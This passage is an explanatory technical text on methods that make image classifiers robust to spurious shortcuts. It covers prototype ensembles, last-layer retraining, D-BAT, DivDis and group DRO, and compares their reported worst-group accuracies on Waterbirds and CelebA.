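More seeds and more layers both leave the loss unchanged, so a network can still reduce it by following the shortcut. Diversified ensembles change the training so that members differ. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, do this cheaply by training one large network and giving it many small classifiers:

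1. They train a ResNet-50 in the standard way, discard its output layer and freeze the rest. The frozen part turns each image x into a list of features, f(x).
2. They draw a random subset of the validation images with equal numbers from each class. If they know the groups, they use equal numbers from each group instead.
3. They train one ensemble member on this subset. The member consists of one point in feature space for each class, called a prototype, and it gives a higher probability to classes whose prototypes are closer to the image.
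4. They draw a new subset and train another member. A penalty now discourages its prototypes from pointing in the same directions as the earlier ones for the same class.
5. They repeat this until they have 15 members, then average the members' probabilities.

In symbols, a member with prototypes p_1, …, p_K gives class y the probability

P(y|x) = exp(−D(f(x), p_y)) / Σ_k exp(−D(f(x), p_k))

where D is a scaled distance between two vectors after each has been shortened or stretched to length 1. The penalty adds up |⟨p, p′⟩|, the absolute inner product, over pairs of prototypes for the same class. It is zero when all of these prototypes are at right angles.

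An older method, called last-layer retraining or deep feature reweighting, uses steps 1 and 2 and then trains an ordinary linear output layer. It works because a network that relies on the background often still has features that describe the bird, but its original output layer gives them too little weight. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that To and colleagues report for all three approaches on the same kind of standard network.

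| Method | Waterbirds, groups unknown | Waterbirds, groups known | CelebA, groups unknown | CelebA, groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 89.0% | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| Prototype ensemble | 91.0% | 91.0% | 81.9% | 87.7% |

Group labels make no difference on Waterbirds because its validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so a subset with equal numbers of each class is also balanced by group. In CelebA, only about 6% of the blond people in the training set are men, and balancing the classes doesn't change that proportion. The "groups unknown" results also depend on some group labels, because To and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images.

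On Waterbirds, retraining on balanced data added 20 points, and the prototype ensemble added 2 more. Across four datasets, using five prototypes per class instead of one raised worst-group accuracy by a relative 2.4% on average, and using 15 raised it by 3.7%. Using more than 15 brought no further gain. When every member learned from the same subset and there was no penalty, the gain levelled off early. Training each member on a random subset helped, and adding the penalty helped further.

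Improving the underlying network's training raised worst-group accuracy more than the extra prototypes did. Stronger augmentation and longer training raised a single standard network's worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 77.9% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 66.5% on CelebA. Adding prototypes to these better-trained networks raised it to 94.1% on Waterbirds and, on CelebA, to 84.6% without group labels and 90.3% with them.

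To and colleagues did not compare their method with a seed ensemble. Each new prototype takes about two minutes to train on most datasets, so training 15 members takes little more compute than training one network, whereas a seed ensemble of 15 takes 15 times as much.

### Members that disagree on unlabelled images

The members of a prototype ensemble all share one set of features. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) presents D-BAT, which trains separate networks that each learn their own features. D-BAT needs extra unlabelled images, preferably ones where the shortcut and the intended feature point to different classes.

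The first network, h₁, gets standard training. The second, h₂, learns from the same labelled images, but with a penalty for agreeing with h₁ on the unlabelled ones. For two classes, the penalty on an image is

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for "waterbird". The expression in brackets is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each answered at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose h₁ follows the background and gives a gull in front of bamboo a waterbird probability of 0.1. If h₂ also gives it 0.1, the penalty is 1.71, but if h₂ gives it 0.9, the penalty is only 0.20. The labelled images still require h₂ to classify ordinary waterbirds correctly, so using the bird is a good way to satisfy both demands. A third network would have to disagree with the first two, and so on.

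In this example, D-BAT has produced a second network that classifies the gull correctly, but the two networks' probabilities average to 0.5, a tie. Averaging can therefore cancel out the second network's correct prediction.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tested plain ensembles of two networks, so their results are the most direct evidence about seed ensembles on Waterbirds. Office-Home has images of 65 kinds of everyday objects, and the networks were trained on product photos and clip art and tested on ordinary photos. Camelyon17 is a cancer detection task in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The unlabelled images in these experiments came from the test distribution.

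| Dataset | Single network | Plain ensemble of two | D-BAT, better member | D-BAT, average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 52.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

The plain ensemble showed no measurable gain on Waterbirds, where the difference of 0.2 points is smaller than the reported margins of 0.4 and 0.5. It gained 1.6 points on Office-Home, which has many classes and no planted shortcut. Its gain of 0.6 points on Camelyon17 is well within the margin of 1.5.

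These are test accuracies, not worst-group accuracies, but the Waterbirds figures still give some information about the minority groups. Standard networks reach about 97% when groups are weighted by their share of the training data, so 86% is almost certainly the plain average, in which minority images count for half. If averaging the networks had raised accuracy on those images by 2 points, it would have lowered accuracy on the majority images by 2.4 points. It could still have helped one minority group and hurt the other.

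The comparison is a little unfair to the plain ensemble, because the single network appears to be the member that did better on validation data. Two members also make a very small ensemble, but when Pagliardini and colleagues tried up to five, the D-BAT ensembles kept a clear advantage over the plain ones on Waterbirds.

D-BAT made a much larger difference when the shortcut worked for every training image. After training on handwritten digits whose colour always matched the digit, a standard network got 12.3% of randomly coloured digits right, little better than guessing, while the better D-BAT network got 90.2%. Pagliardini and colleagues did not test plain ensembles on this task because they expected every member to fail.

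D-BAT's accuracy depends heavily on the unlabelled images. In another of these tests, each picture joined a digit to a photo of a car or truck, and only the photo identified the class at test time. D-BAT reached 73.3% with unlabelled pictures from the test distribution but only 58.0% when the unlabelled photos showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

DivDis, from Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), uses unlabelled images slightly differently. It trains a single network with two output layers, or heads. Each head must fit the labelled images, while a penalty makes their predictions on the unlabelled images statistically independent.

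Lee and colleagues chose independence because two heads can use the same feature and still disagree on every image, if one always predicts the opposite of the other. Suppose that half of the unlabelled waterbirds and half of the unlabelled landbirds are on water. A head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background then agree on half of the images, and one head's prediction gives no information about the other's.

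DivDis keeps one head rather than averaging them. It uses labels for a few images on which the heads disagree most, 16 by default, and selects the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues report that DivDis improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by over 15% when they tuned it without background labels. When the shortcut always worked in the training data, DivDis with four labelled target images did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

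### Why diversity is not enough

DivDis needs those labels because its training objective doesn't distinguish a good head from a bad one. If bird and background always match in training, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background both fit the labels perfectly, and the independence penalty is the same if the two heads swap roles. In ordinary Waterbirds, the 240 minority images provide some evidence that the label depends on the bird, but a network can also memorise those images.

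Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could instead look at heat maps and pick the head that responds to the bird. That also requires outside knowledge, namely that the task is about birds. Averaging avoids the choice by using both heads, which makes sense only if the good head is more confident where they disagree. In the table above, picking one D-BAT member on validation data beat averaging by 1.2 points on both Waterbirds and Camelyon17. Averaging did better only on Office-Home.

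Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove that a diverse set of members may not contain a good one. For two classes and n unlabelled images, there can be 2n − 1 members that all fit the training data, where any two agree on at most half of the unlabelled images and none gets more than half of those images right.

A case with four images shows how this can happen. Suppose that three members each get two images right:

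| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Member B | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Member C | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Majority vote | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Every pair of members agrees on exactly two of the four images, so they are as diverse as the condition requires. Each member scores 50%, no better than guessing, and the vote scores 25%.

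In practice, a network's architecture and pretraining make some ways of labelling images more likely than others, so Benoit and colleagues expected the choice of network to affect the results. They tested D-BAT and DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training. The second-best combination of architecture and pretraining was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best, depending on the dataset and method. The best choice on Waterbirds was not the best on Office-Home, and the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did badly on both.

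Adding more members to the ensemble did not make up for using a worse network. The table shows worst-group accuracy on this version of Waterbirds, using the second-best network for each method.

| Members | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.1% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 57.1% | 48.4% |

Each score is for the best member of its set. A user who had to pick a member without knowing which was best could do no better and might do worse. D-BAT trains its members one after another, so the constant 57.1% means none of the three later networks scored higher than the better of the first two.

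Benoit and colleagues also varied how often the shortcut gave the right class in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always wrong there, and DivDis did best when it was right half of the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these settings. This is because the two methods reward different amounts of disagreement between networks. If 100 unlabelled birds are all on the "wrong" background, a network that uses the bird disagrees with one that uses the background on all 100, which is what D-BAT rewards. If only 50 are, the networks disagree on 50, which is what DivDis rewards, while D-BAT rewards still more disagreement.

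The Waterbirds test set is of the second kind, so it suits DivDis better. Unlabelled photos collected in the same way as the training set would make the task harder, because the background would match the bird in 95% of them. Both methods fell to chance as this share approached 100%.

The best architecture can depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images. With one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet18 scored 56.7%. With the other, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet18 scored 77.0%. Benoit and colleagues built both sets to produce this reversal, so the result doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

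### Training with group labels

If the groups are known, a network doesn't need to find the right feature by disagreeing with another one. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the loss so that the network minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g. Whenever the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, training minimises only their loss. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. It also needs strong regularisation, because a network that has memorised the training set has almost no loss in any group, so minimising the highest group loss has almost no effect.

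Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the smaller set used in the retraining. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) compares both methods with standard training and with its own method, which uses no group labels. That method clusters the training images by their features, generates artificial images to fill out the rare clusters, and then retrains the last layer on a balanced artificial set.

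| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 73.2% | 90.8% | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 93.5% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 89.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 93.9% |

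Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The worst-group results for last-layer retraining match those in To and colleagues' paper, including the error margins, so Luo and colleagues probably took them from earlier work instead of running the method themselves. For group DRO on Waterbirds, To and colleagues report 91.4%, 1.5 points more than Luo and colleagues do.

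Such differences are far too small to explain the gap to standard training. In To and colleagues' results, where both methods start from the same kind of network, last-layer retraining with group labels removed 64% of the worst group's errors on Waterbirds and 68% on CelebA. Averaging 20 networks removed 14% of the errors on blond men in *FAIR-Ensemble*, although those networks were unusually weak. The three robust methods improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but their average accuracy is 2 to 5 points lower than with standard training.

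### Averaging robust networks

The two approaches can also be combined by averaging several networks that already avoid the shortcut. Let q be the chance that a network trained from a random seed classifies a given image correctly. Most images in the worst group then have q above one half, so averaging should do little harm. How much it helps depends on the remaining errors. Suppose 90% of a group's images have q = 0.95 and the other 10% have q = 0.4. A single network is right on 89.5% of the group on average, and a majority vote of very many networks is right on 90%. If the difficult images had q = 0.6 instead, the vote would raise accuracy from 91.5% to 100%.

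The available results are closer to the first case. To and colleagues trained several linear output layers on random, group-balanced subsets and averaged them. This worked about as well as the original version of last-layer retraining, which averages only three layers. They also combined three kinds of classifier by vote, using the same features and again group-balanced data. The vote had a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% on Waterbirds and 89.6% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for last-layer retraining.

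All of these classifiers use the same frozen network, so they share any weakness in its features. Separately trained networks could differ more. Claucich and colleagues' seed ensembles gained 1.5 points for men on CelebA with the hair-colour shortcut removed from the training data, which gives some idea of what averaging separately trained networks might add.
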